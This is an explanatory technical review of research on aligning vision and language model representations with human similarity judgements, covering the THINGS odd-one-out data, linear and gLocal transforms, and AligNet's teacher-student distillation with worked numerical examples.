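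In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) built two tables of similarities between 48 objects from Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes images and text. The table based on the model's answers to prompts had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, compared with 0.42 for the table based on its vectors. The two tables had a correlation of only 0.38 with each other. For Llama 3.1, a language model tested on text alone, the choice between answers and vectors made little difference (0.51 and 0.49). A good prompted score is thus weak evidence that a multimodal model's vectors will give human-like similarities when reused for another task.

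### Which concepts language models share with people

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues investigated what language models base their choices on. They repeated the THINGS task with GPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the images. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets. They then summarised each model's choices with 66 numbers per object, as other researchers had done with the human choices.

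These numbers capture much of the broad category structure. The researchers averaged the numbers for the known members of each of 18 categories, such as animals and food, then assigned each remaining object to the category with the nearest average. This gave the right category for 83.4% of objects with GPT-3.5's numbers, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with the human ones, compared with about 10% for guessing. GPT-3.5 did better than Gemini without using any images, so text provides much of this structure.

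The study also reports accuracies of 56.7% for GPT-3.5, 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people. These measure how well each set of 66 numbers predicts further choices from the same source, whether a model or people, not how often the models agreed with people.

The models and people both had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for tubular, round and grid-like shapes. The language models had narrower groupings, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, that did not appear separately in the human data. People may count vegetables under food, so the lack of a separate dimension doesn't mean that they fail to distinguish vegetables from other food.

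Language models seem to rely on appearance less than people do, whereas other researchers found that VGG-16 and similar networks rely on it more. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in language models with a different method. Their paper, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience captured the features of concepts that don't depend on the senses or on movement, but not those that do. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which analysed the same number of words, links GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to its additional training on images. Text and pictures therefore seem to provide different parts of human conceptual knowledge.

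Adding pictures doesn't help with every test, though. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models a triplet task using the names of 128 THINGS objects, asking each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third. Training on images as well as text had little influence on how closely the results matched human data. The number of parameters, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion, also had little influence.

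Instruction tuning, additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, was among the best predictors of agreement with people. Studdiford and colleagues interpret this to mean that the tuned models' concepts are better aligned with people's. But a model without instruction tuning may score badly because it handles the question poorly, even if it has the relevant knowledge. A test that relies on prompts can't easily separate these explanations.

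Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and all the Gemini versions in these experiments, so the scores don't show whether current models still fall short on broad categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored six points higher than 2.0 Flash on coarse-grained triplets, which suggests that later models could do better still.

*Aligned Machine* (2026) tests a different kind of system, multimodal embedding models, against people's comparative judgements. These models turn pictures and text into vectors in the same space. They agreed with people on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images, 51.5% to 56.1% of comparisons between images and text, and fewer still between texts, where some fell below 50%. With only 100 image comparisons, each score has a margin of error of several points, so the differences between the models mean little. But every model agreed with people most often on images and least often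 on texts. Putting text and pictures in one space evidently doesn't guarantee human-like similarities in either.

### What very different models have in common

Even if size, data and objective each explain only part of the gap, the models might still be converging on something human-like. Mahner and colleagues looked for what 162 vision models have in common. They used 12 photographs of each THINGS object, 22,248 in all. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every pair of photographs. They then gave each photograph 50 non-negative numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two photographs' lists was as close as possible to their similarity.

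One of these 50 dimensions might have high values for animals and another for striped things. To find out which dimensions recur, the researchers took every pair of models and matched each dimension of one with a different dimension of the other, making the overall match as close as possible. For each dimension, they averaged the squared cosine similarity with its matches in the other 161 models and corrected for matches expected by chance. A score near 1 would mean that almost every model has the dimension, and a score near 0 that only one model has it.

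The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Even separate analyses of the same model typically reached only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions were quite consistent, but far from identical. Online participants looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. In 80% of the most shared dimensions, they saw a common object or concept, sometimes combined with a similar appearance.

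A model's ImageNet accuracy and number of parameters were almost unrelated to how many of these shared dimensions it had (correlations of −0.04 and 0.08). Mahner and colleagues also found no significant effect of architecture among 64 ImageNet classifiers, or of using ImageNet-21K in place of the smaller ImageNet. Training did matter when it was very narrow. Among ResNet-50 networks each trained on a single visual task, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture, though all of them scored low compared with the full set of models.

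Models with more shared dimensions also agreed better with people on the odd-one-out task, with a correlation of 0.76. To check that the shared dimensions were responsible, the researchers split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted 42% of human choices and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more shared dimensions are therefore closer to human judgement, but they still fall far short of the noise ceiling.

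Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained to better match human judgements. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the effect of changing a model. But the retrained models also learned from another vision model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

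When the researchers removed dimensions one at a time, the ones a model shared with people contributed no more to its similarities than the idiosyncratic ones. This may explain why models can share human-like dimensions and still disagree with people. A model may have a dimension for animals, but a dimension with no clear meaning can have just as much influence on whether it places a lizard nearer to a dog or to a plant.

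## How can a simple transformation bring a model closer to human judgements?

If a model has human-like dimensions but gives them too little weight, reweighting its dimensions might bring it closer to human judgements without changing the network. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers developed several methods that transform only the vectors a network produces. In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues built on these methods and replaced them with AligNet, which uses such a transformation only to prepare a teacher model, then retrains whole networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

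### One weight per dimension

The dot product of two vectors adds up one product per dimension. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, gave each of these products its own weight. The similarity of images i and j becomes

s(i, j) = w₁·f₁(i)·f₁(j) + w₂·f₂(i)·f₂(j) + …

where f₁(i) is the first number in the vector for image i and w₁ is the weight of the first dimension. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product.

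Suppose a model has only two dimensions, one for green, leafy texture and one for being an animal. Its vectors are (2, 1) for a lizard, (2, 0) for a cabbage and (0, 2) for a dog.

| Pair | Both weights 1 | Texture weight 0.5, animal weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| lizard and cabbage | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| lizard and dog | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| cabbage and dog | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

With equal weights, the lizard and the cabbage are the closest pair, so the dog is the odd one out. After reweighting, texture counts for less and the cabbage is the odd one out, although the three vectors contain the same information as before.

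Peterson and colleagues fitted the weights to the human ratings described earlier, which cover six sets of 120 images each. Their best network, VGG, produces 4,096 numbers per image, so they risked fitting noise. They therefore used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error of the predicted ratings plus a penalty on large weights. The table shows the share of the variation in human ratings that VGG's similarities explained.

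| Image set | Original vectors | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied objects | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The large gains for new pairs are partly due to how the test was set up. Each image belongs to 119 pairs, so when a pair is held back from fitting the regression, both of its images have usually been used in the fitting as part of other pairs. When the researchers held back whole images instead, the average gain over the six sets fell from about 0.31 to 0.12.

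Weights fitted to one category also did not help with the others. Those fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variation in the furniture ratings. In all 30 pairings of one set for fitting with another for testing, the reweighted vectors did worse than the original ones. This makes sense if the weights act like attention. The features that distinguish one fruit from another are not the ones that distinguish chairs, so ratings of fruit provide no evidence about how much the chair features should count. When Peterson and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all six sets at once, the variation explained rose from 30% to 60%.

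They also tested whether the reweighted similarities predicted anything besides ratings. They used the original and the reweighted similarities to sort new images into two, three or four groups, then asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned the groups based on the reweighted similarities more easily than those based on the original ones.

### A full linear map

Reweighting is most useful if each dimension corresponds to something people care about, but Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, argue that there is no reason to expect that it does. The axes are arbitrary because a classifier's last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, so rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in that matrix would give exactly the same answers.

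Rotating the toy example by 45 degrees shows the problem. The vectors become roughly (2.12, −0.71) for the lizard, (1.41, −1.41) for the cabbage and (1.41, 1.41) for the dog. Their dot products are still 4, 2 and 0, but each dimension now mixes texture with being an animal. With weights u and v on the two dimensions, the similarity is 3u + v for lizard and cabbage and 3u − v for lizard and dog, so no positive weights can make the lizard more similar to the dog than to the cabbage.

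A linear map solves this by mixing dimensions as well as weighting them. It replaces each vector x with

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a square table of numbers (a matrix) and b is a list of constants. Every number in the new vector is a weighted sum of all the old numbers, plus a constant. In the example, W could turn the space back by 45 degrees and then reweight it. The price is a much larger number of values to fit. For a vector of 768 numbers, W has 589,824 entries, whereas reweighting needs only 768.

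Attarian and colleagues compared the two approaches on 208 photographs of birds. People saw one bird and chose the more similar of two others, or the two most similar of eight. VGG-16's original vectors correctly predicted 67.8% of the resulting comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Peterson and colleagues' method predicted 78.0%, and the best linear model predicted 90.3%. These figures are for new combinations of familiar photographs. Accuracy was lower on new photographs.

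The best model also allowed similarity to be asymmetric, so that bird A could resemble bird B more than B resembled A. A map of the form x′ = Wx + b can't produce this asymmetry, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order. Such a map alone would therefore fall somewhat short of the best model's 90.3%.

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to the odd-one-out choices in THINGS, without the constants b. They looked for the W that minimises

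−(1/n) Σ log p(pair that the person kept together) + λ‖W‖²

The sum runs over n triplets, and p is the softmax probability of a pair, calculated from the transformed vectors. Minimising the first term finds the map under which the recorded human choices are most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. In the earlier triplet of a dog, a cat and a car, the model gave the dog and cat pair a probability of 0.71. If the person picked the car as the odd one out, the triplet adds −ln 0.71, or about 0.34, to the sum. If the person picked the cat, leaving the dog with the car, it adds −ln 0.16, or about 1.83. The fit therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as its choice, and a map that makes every choice more extreme adds a large amount to the sum whenever people disagree with it.

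The second term is the sum of the squared entries of W, multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large entries that would fit the training choices too closely.

To test the map fairly, the researchers split the 1,854 objects rather than the triplets, using two thirds for fitting and one third for testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two sets. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, later repeated the fit with the constants included. For CLIP ViT-L, agreement on held-out THINGS triplets rose from 46.71% to 60.13%. The same map raised the model's correlation with the two arrangement datasets from 0.355 to 0.638 and from 0.363 to 0.732, although the fit used no data from either.

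### What the success of a linear map implies

A linear map applies the same W and b to every picture, and it can only recombine numbers that the network has already computed. If it moves lizards towards dogs when neither was among the objects used for fitting, the original vectors must already have contained something that animals have in common. The model already had much of the information that people use to judge similarity, but weighted it differently.

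The 2022 study tested this more directly by using the networks' vectors to predict each dimension that VICE had found in human choices. For most networks, linear regression explained over 70% of the variation in the most important human dimensions, but it did worse on less important ones, including sport and royalty. Even after the fit, the best models remained below the noise ceiling. The missing information may be absent from the vectors, or extracting it may require a non-linear transformation, which the researchers did not try.

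A good score after fitting is also weak evidence about how the model arranged things beforehand. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared several models' similarity tables for the THINGS images and found that the tables typically had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with one another before fitting and were much more alike afterwards. Models that started out very different can therefore end up with nearly the same arrangement, which mostly reflects the human choices used for the fit.

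Another limit is that a map of this kind gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, regardless of context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with a fixed map picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who saw a picture of a deer as context picked the canoe, because the cart picture also contained an animal. A model that calculates new weights from the context picture also picked the canoe. Across the whole dataset, such models improved accuracy by up to 15% over a fixed map.

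### How fitting human choices can damage a representation

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a transformation fitted only to human choices, which they call the naive transform, improves a representation's global structure but worsens its local structure. Global structure is the arrangement of broad groups, such as animals and tools. Local structure is which images lie closest to one another, and a classifier needs it to tell an otter from a warthog.

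The damage occurs because THINGS triplets show three randomly chosen objects, so people mostly decide by broad category. A transformation can predict these choices well while discarding pose, colour and the number of objects in an image. The penalty on W doesn't prevent this, because it pulls the entries towards zero rather than towards values that would leave the space unchanged.

The table lists some of the pairs of THINGS objects whose cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) in CLIP ViT-L changed most. The last column shows results for the gLocal transform, the researchers' remedy.

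| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| otter and warthog | 0.305 | 0.006 | 0.382 |
| curry and scrambled egg | 0.303 | 0.005 | 0.401 |
| cat and traffic light | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.982 |
| handcuff and sugar cube | 0.273 | 1.308 | 0.904 |

In the original space, the cat is closer to the traffic light than the otter is to the warthog. The naive transform corrects this but also puts the otter and the warthog at almost the same point. The gLocal transform keeps the otter and the warthog apart while moving the cat much further from the traffic light.

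The researchers also compared the nearest neighbours of 50,000 ImageNet images before and after the naive transform, and only 12.2% of the images kept the same one. With five labelled examples per class, the transform lowered CLIP ViT-L's average classification accuracy over six datasets from 67.71% to 47.62%, and the two other CLIP models in this comparison lost 12 and 20 points.

### The gLocal objective

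The name gLocal combines "global" and "local". The method still fits a single linear map, but it chooses W and b to minimise a sum of three terms:

(1 − α) · global loss + α · local loss + λ · ‖W − mI‖²

The global loss is the maximum-likelihood term from before, which falls as the transformed vectors predict more of the human choices.

The local loss measures how much the map changes each image's neighbourhood, and it needs no human data. For every image in a large set from ImageNet, the researchers calculate its cosine similarity to all the others and turn these similarities into probabilities with a softmax, so close neighbours get high probabilities. They do this for the original and the transformed vectors, then compare the two lists using cross-entropy, which multiplies each original probability by the negative logarithm of the new one and sums the results. Suppose a poodle image has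 three neighbours with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.80, its lowest possible value, if the map leaves these probabilities unchanged, and rises to 1.43 if the map swaps the first two.

The third term penalises only departures of W from uniform scaling, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and m is the average of W's diagonal entries. Multiplying by mI therefore scales every vector by the same factor, which doesn't change the angles between them.

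The number α sets the balance between human choices and existing neighbourhoods. For two of the CLIP models, the best value was 0.1, which gives human choices nine tenths of the weight. The researchers selected α and λ by how well the map predicted human choices, not by its classification performance, so they did not tune the method to the practical tests below.

Under gLocal, 76.3% of the images kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people hardly fell. CLIP ViT-L scored 60.05% on THINGS, compared with 60.13% under the naive transform. A transform can both preserve neighbours and match human judgements because these goals mostly concern different directions in the space. The gLocal space resembles the naive one along the ten directions in which the vectors vary most, and is closer to the original along the remaining 758.

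The third term, which pulls W towards the identity matrix instead of towards zero, accounts for most of gLocal's improvement over the naive transform. The local loss contributes less. A version without the local loss, which relies on the third term alone to protect the original space, preserved 73.7% of nearest neighbours. Its average few-shot accuracy was within 0.6 points of gLocal's for all four CLIP models, and it detected anomalies slightly better for two of them.

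### Where gLocal helped

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested few-shot learning by training a simple classifier on five examples per class. Entity-13 and Entity-30 group ImageNet classes into 13 and 30 broad categories, and their test images come from ImageNet classes that were not among the classifier's examples. CIFAR-100 coarse also uses broad categories. The other datasets have narrower classes of objects (CIFAR-100), scenes (SUN397) and textures (DTD). The table compares accuracy before and after the gLocal transform for two CLIP models, one from OpenAI and one trained on the open LAION-2B collection, and for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

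| Dataset | CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI) | CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 65.34% → 71.94% | 65.98% → 71.24% | 49.27% → 59.18% |
| Entity-30 | 66.92% → 69.97% | 65.64% → 67.93% | 50.16% → 54.11% |
| CIFAR-100 coarse | 66.97% → 68.48% | 72.43% → 73.48% | 50.99% → 49.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.22% → 73.03% | 79.01% → 78.48% | 47.99% → 44.75% |
| SUN397 | 69.87% → 71.13% | 71.62% → 72.62% | 47.17% → 44.26% |
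| DTD | 62.84% → 63.27% | 69.49% → 68.44% | 54.02% → 51.49% |

The largest gains are on Entity-13, where the classifier has to recognise unfamiliar members of very broad categories. One would expect this if the benefit comes from better global structure. The gains on narrow distinctions are small, and the LAION-2B model loses about a point on textures.

The researchers also combined gLocal with Tip-Adapter, a few-shot learning method for models trained on images and text. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L, this raised accuracy on Entity-13 from 68.17% to 77.15%. For a CLIP model trained on the smaller LAION-400M collection, it lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by 0.8 to 3.7 points.

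In anomaly detection, a system is given only normal images, such as cats, and has to flag anything else. The researchers scored each new image by its average distance from the five nearest normal ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that an anomalous image gets a higher score than a normal one (50% for guessing). gLocal raised the average AUROC for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L from 90.16% to 95.19%. The largest gain, from 73.69% to 87.11%, was on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the test images came from different subclasses than the normal examples. Across all four CLIP models, gLocal improved 35 of 40 results.

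The naive transform did less harm here than in few-shot learning. It raised the average AUROC for two of the three CLIP models with a reported average and lowered it for the third.

As a control, the researchers replaced each human choice with one of the two objects that the person had not picked, then fitted the transform again. The resulting vectors did slightly worse than the original ones on the practical tasks and much worse than gLocal. The gains therefore depend on the content of the choices, not just on the fitting procedure. But the control doesn't show that the choices had to come from people, since category labels might have provided similar information about which objects belong together.

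### Where it failed

Networks trained only on ImageNet mostly got worse after the transformation. In the 2023 paper's detailed results, all four of these networks lost few-shot accuracy on all four datasets other than Entity-13 and Entity-30, by up to seven points, although the main text describes the effect on those datasets as close to zero. In anomaly detection, their scores fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. ResNet-50's score, for example, fell from 94.74% to 89.74% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

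Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that gLocal works only if a network's vectors already capture the concepts people use to organise objects, and that the vectors of ImageNet networks may not capture them. This fits the results on THINGS, where most ImageNet networks matched human judgements less closely than models with broader training did, even after a linear map. If the concepts are missing from the vectors, no linear map can add them, and the network itself has to change.

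## How does AligNet retrain a whole network on human-like judgements?

In the 2025 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues used THINGS to fit a linear map to several models, but the map had limits. SigLIP ViT-B's agreement with people rose from 43.20% to 61.53%, while that of ViT-L, which was trained only on ImageNet, rose from 34.84% to only 44.40%, about where SigLIP ViT-B had started. To improve ViT-L further, the researchers had to adjust its 305 million weights.

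THINGS is poorly suited to that job because its millions of choices concern only 1,854 photographs. According to Lampinen and Greff, large vision models trained directly on so few images immediately overfit, learning those particular photographs instead of something general, and forget many of their earlier skills. Asking people about more photographs would be expensive. Collecting ten million triplets the way researchers collected Levels, with five answers per triplet and 330 triplets per person, would require about 150,000 participants and £1.3 million in payments.

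AligNet uses a model instead of human participants to label its training pictures. The researchers first adjust one strong model, the teacher, until the similarities it computes between pictures resemble human judgements. They then use the teacher to label ten million triplets of other pictures, and train further models, the students, to reproduce those labels, a method called distillation.

### Turning single choices into probabilities

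For most triplets, THINGS records only one person's answer. If that person picked the car as the odd one out from a dog, a cat and a car, the record doesn't show whether almost everyone would agree or opinion would be split. Muttenthaler and colleagues wanted the teacher to match people's uncertainty as well as their choices, so they needed to estimate that uncertainty for every triplet.

They took this estimate from VICE, which describes each object by a list of numbers fitted to people's choices. VICE can estimate how people would divide over a triplet that only one person judged, because each object appears in thousands of other triplets. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) represents each number by a bell curve of plausible values, with a mean and a standard deviation. The curve is narrower when the choices determine the value more precisely.

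To calculate probabilities for a triplet, VICE draws one value at random from each bell curve and replaces negative values with zero. It then computes the three dot products and applies the softmax, which gives one set of probabilities. It repeats this many times and averages the results. In 2025, the researchers used 50 draws, because that number gave the best predictions on validation data. Suppose there were only two draws for the dog, cat and car:

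| Pair that stays together | First draw | Second draw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| dog and car | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| cat and car | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The average can be close to an even split for two reasons. The three pairs may be about equally similar, in which case every draw gives nearly equal probabilities. Or the choices may provide little information about one of the objects, in which case the draws differ but their differences average out.

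VICE also assumes that an object's value on a dimension is either close to zero or drawn from a wide range. This suits a dimension such as food, which is irrelevant to most objects but can vary widely among the rest. VICE drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value that is very probably above zero. In the 2022 experiments, this left about 44 dimensions for THINGS.

The researchers tested VICE's probabilities on 1,000 triplets that 25 people each had judged. VICE's most probable answer matched 63.8% of the human choices, compared with an estimated maximum of 67.3%. They also measured how far its probabilities were from the actual split of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 0.100, compared with 0.366 when every pair is given a probability of one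 third. On average, VICE therefore predicts fairly well how people's answers are split.

VICE fits a single set of numbers to everyone, so it can't distinguish a triplet that each person is unsure about from one on which two groups firmly disagree, because both produce the same split in answers.

### Fitting the teacher

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m. Muttenthaler and colleagues left its weights unchanged and fitted a linear map with constants, x′ = Wx + b, to its output. They chose W and b to minimise

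(1/n) Σ Σ v · ln(v/t) + λ‖W − mI‖²

The outer sum runs over the n triplets and the inner sum over the three pairs in each. For each pair, v is the probability from VICE, and t is the teacher's probability, a softmax over the dot products of the transformed vectors. The inner sum is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The second term is gLocal's penalty for W departing from uniform scaling, with λ, m and I as before. The researchers call the result the uncertainty distillation transformation.

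Earlier fits used the recorded choice itself as the target. Suppose the one person who saw the dog, the cat and the car made the unusual choice of the dog as the odd one out, leaving the cat and the car as the pair. A teacher that gave this pair a probability of 0.13 would have a loss of −ln 0.13, or about 2.04, although most people would have chosen differently. With VICE's probabilities as the target, the same teacher has no loss if VICE also gives 0.13, so one unusual answer has little influence. But people's answers now reach the teacher only through VICE, so any systematic error in VICE also affects the teacher.

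The penalty protects the fine distinctions that SigLIP has already learned. Without it, they could be lost, because W has about 1.3 million entries and the fit uses only 1,854 photographs.

The fit raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS test triplets from 44.24% to 61.70%, against a noise ceiling of 66.67%. This moved accuracy from about a third of the way between chance and the ceiling to 85% of the way.

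Unlike the gLocal objective that Muttenthaler and colleagues used in 2023, the new one has no separate term for preserving each image's neighbours. It takes less computation because it needs no second set of images. On Levels, the new transformation did as well as gLocal or better at matching people's choices and at predicting their disagreement and response times. This comparison doesn't show how much the probabilities helped, because the two methods also differ in the neighbour term.

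### Choosing which pictures to compare

The researchers took new pictures from the ImageNet training set, which has 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. If they had drawn triplets at random, as Hebart and colleagues did for THINGS, about 99.7% of the triplets would have shown three different classes. In a triplet of a trumpet, a mushroom and a canoe, for example, the three similarities may all be low and nearly equal, which gives a student model little to learn from.

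Instead, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the teacher's transformed vector for every photograph and grouped the vectors with k-means. K-means starts with k cluster centres and assigns each image to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Adding clusters always brings images closer to their centres, so the researchers chose k by the elbow criterion, which is the point after which more clusters bring little improvement.

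Each triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another. The researchers describe the clusters as superordinate categories, so a cluster can contain quite different things. A triplet might combine a lizard and a dog from one cluster with a trumpet from another. The original ViT-B places lizards near some plants and fruits, and training on triplets like this can move them closer to other animals.

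ImageNet's own labels could also have supplied two similar images and one different one. But two images with the same label might both show an iguana, and that pair wouldn't connect iguanas with dogs. Clustering also works on unlabelled pictures.

Because the clusters come from the transformed vectors, human judgements influence both which images appear together in a triplet and how the teacher labels them. A student trained on these triplets can therefore learn some of the broad category structure from the sampling alone.

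### Labels that no person gave

The AligNet dataset consists of ten million of these triplets with the teacher's labels. For each one, the teacher computes the three similarities and turns them into probabilities. The label may not match the clusters, because an image near the edge of its cluster may be more similar to the image from the other cluster than to its partner.

A THINGS photograph appears in about 7,600 judged triplets on average, while an ImageNet photograph appears in about 23 of AligNet's. But AligNet has almost 700 times as many photographs, so a student can't do well just by memorising how a small set of images should be arranged. Lampinen and Greff credit this diversity with making it safe to retrain all of the students' weights.

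However, nobody checked the ten million answers. They are predictions of what people would say, made by a model fitted to another model's output. The teacher has to extrapolate from one photograph of each THINGS object to many photographs of ImageNet's classes, including dozens of dog breeds. If it misjudges some kind of object, the students learn the same mistake, and more triplets from the same teacher won't correct it.

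Levels provides a check on the labels, because its photographs also come from ImageNet and people did judge those triplets.

| Triplets in Levels | Teacher before the map | Teacher after the map | Human noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 50.24% | 68.03% | 61.92% |
| Fine-grained | 57.27% | 58.86% | 65.92% |
| Class-boundary | 90.42% | 93.11% | 89.21% |

The teacher matches the majority answer more often than a typical participant does on coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets, which supports using it as a stand-in for people on broad distinctions. On fine-grained triplets, fitting the map to human choices improved the teacher's score by less than two points, and the score remains below the ceiling. This weakness probably does limited damage to the dataset, because one image in every AligNet triplet comes from a different cluster, so few triplets show three things of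 the same kind.

The human choices determined only W and b. Everything else in the teacher that produced the labels came from SigLIP's training on images and text, so a student might improve because it has learned from a strong model rather than from people. To separate these effects, the researchers made a control dataset, UnAligNet, using the same teacher without the map.

Even the human judgements come from a particular population. As Muttenthaler and colleagues note, VICE summarises the choices of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and a chef might group foods differently from the average worker. The teacher predicts one shared answer, which the students learn for a much larger set of pictures.

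### Training the students

A student can't simply copy the teacher's vectors, because the numbers in the two models' vectors don't correspond. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore compare the models by their similarities within each triplet. They adjust all the student's weights to minimise

(1/B) Σ Σ t · ln(t/s) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

B is the number of triplets in a training batch. The sums again run over the triplets and the three pairs in each. For each pair, t is the teacher's probability and s is the student's. θ is the list of the student's current weights, and θ₀ is the list of its weights before this training began. The second term adds up the squared differences between θ and θ₀, and λ sets the term's strength. This λ is set separately from the one used for the teacher.

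Both probabilities come from a softmax over the similarities divided by a temperature, which is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student. The researchers found these values by trying a range of settings. A high temperature makes sense when a student's dot products are large. Suppose they are 140 for dog and cat, 127 for dog and car, and 93 for cat and car. Without the temperature, the first pair would have a probability above 0.9999. After division by 100, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

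If the teacher gives the same pairs probabilities of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, the calculation is as follows.

| Pair | Teacher (t) | Student (s) | t · ln(t/s) | s − t | Student's similarity should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.407 | −0.31 | rise |
| dog and car | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.125 | +0.19 | fall |
| cat and car | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.085 | +0.12 | fall |

The three terms add up to a divergence of about 0.20 nats. The gradient of this loss with respect to each similarity, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that similarity, is (s − t) divided by the student's temperature. Training moves against the gradient, so this triplet pushes the dog-cat similarity up and the other two down, and it pushes the dog-car similarity down more strongly. The gradient is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

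The student already chose the right odd one out, since dog and cat were its closest pair. Training makes this choice clearer, though the student's odd-one-out accuracy would not change. The change in each similarity also depends on the other triplets, because the same weights process every image.

### What a soft label adds

In machine learning, a soft label is a set of probabilities and a hard label is a single choice. A hard label for this triplet would record only that the car is the odd one out. The soft label also shows how much the pairs differ in similarity. The natural logarithm of 0.71/0.16 is about 1.5, the gap between the teacher's similarities for the first two pairs (2.0 and 0.5 in the original example). Likewise, the logarithm of 0.71/0.13 gives the gap of 1.7 between the first pair and the third. A student can therefore learn the relations among all three images from a single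 triplet.

The difference between hard and soft labels matters most for unclear triplets. Suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and the student gives 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. Both pick the same odd one out, but the student is much too confident. With a hard label, training would push the 0.71 higher, since the loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. With the soft label, the divergence is about 0.23 nats, and training lowers the student's probability towards 0.38. Soft labels can teach a student when to be uncertain, provided the teacher's uncertainty resembles people's.

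The penalty on the weights protects what the student learned before. AligNet's triplets mostly concern broad relations, so a student could match them while losing details it needs to tell similar things apart. The penalty discourages large changes to the weights. It plays a similar role to the penalty on the teacher's W but is less direct, because small changes to millions of weights can still rearrange the vectors considerably and change which images are nearest neighbours.

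### Which models the researchers retrained

The main experiments use seven students: the ImageNet classifiers ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, and the ViT-B versions of DINO, DINOv2, CapPa and SigLIP. The researchers used only Vision Transformers because Muttenthaler and colleagues had found in 2022 that architecture hardly affected agreement with people. The three classifiers have about 22, 87 and 305 million weights, which allows a comparison by size. For some tests, the researchers added CLIP ViT-B and SigLIP 2 ViT-B, a newer version of SigLIP. They also trained SigLIP-So400m on the labels it had helped to produce, making it both teacher and student.

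Another ViT-B started from random weights and was trained only on AligNet, for a million steps. It needed its own settings, including a student temperature of 1,000. This model shows which abilities a network can learn from the triplets alone and which depend on earlier training.

Fine-tuning an existing vision model takes several orders of magnitude less computing than retraining it from scratch, according to BIFOLD's *When AI “thinks” like us*, a statement from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The statement gives no figures. The teacher has to label the triplets only once, and any number of students can then use them. The students don't need to have learned from text, because the loss uses only their image vectors.

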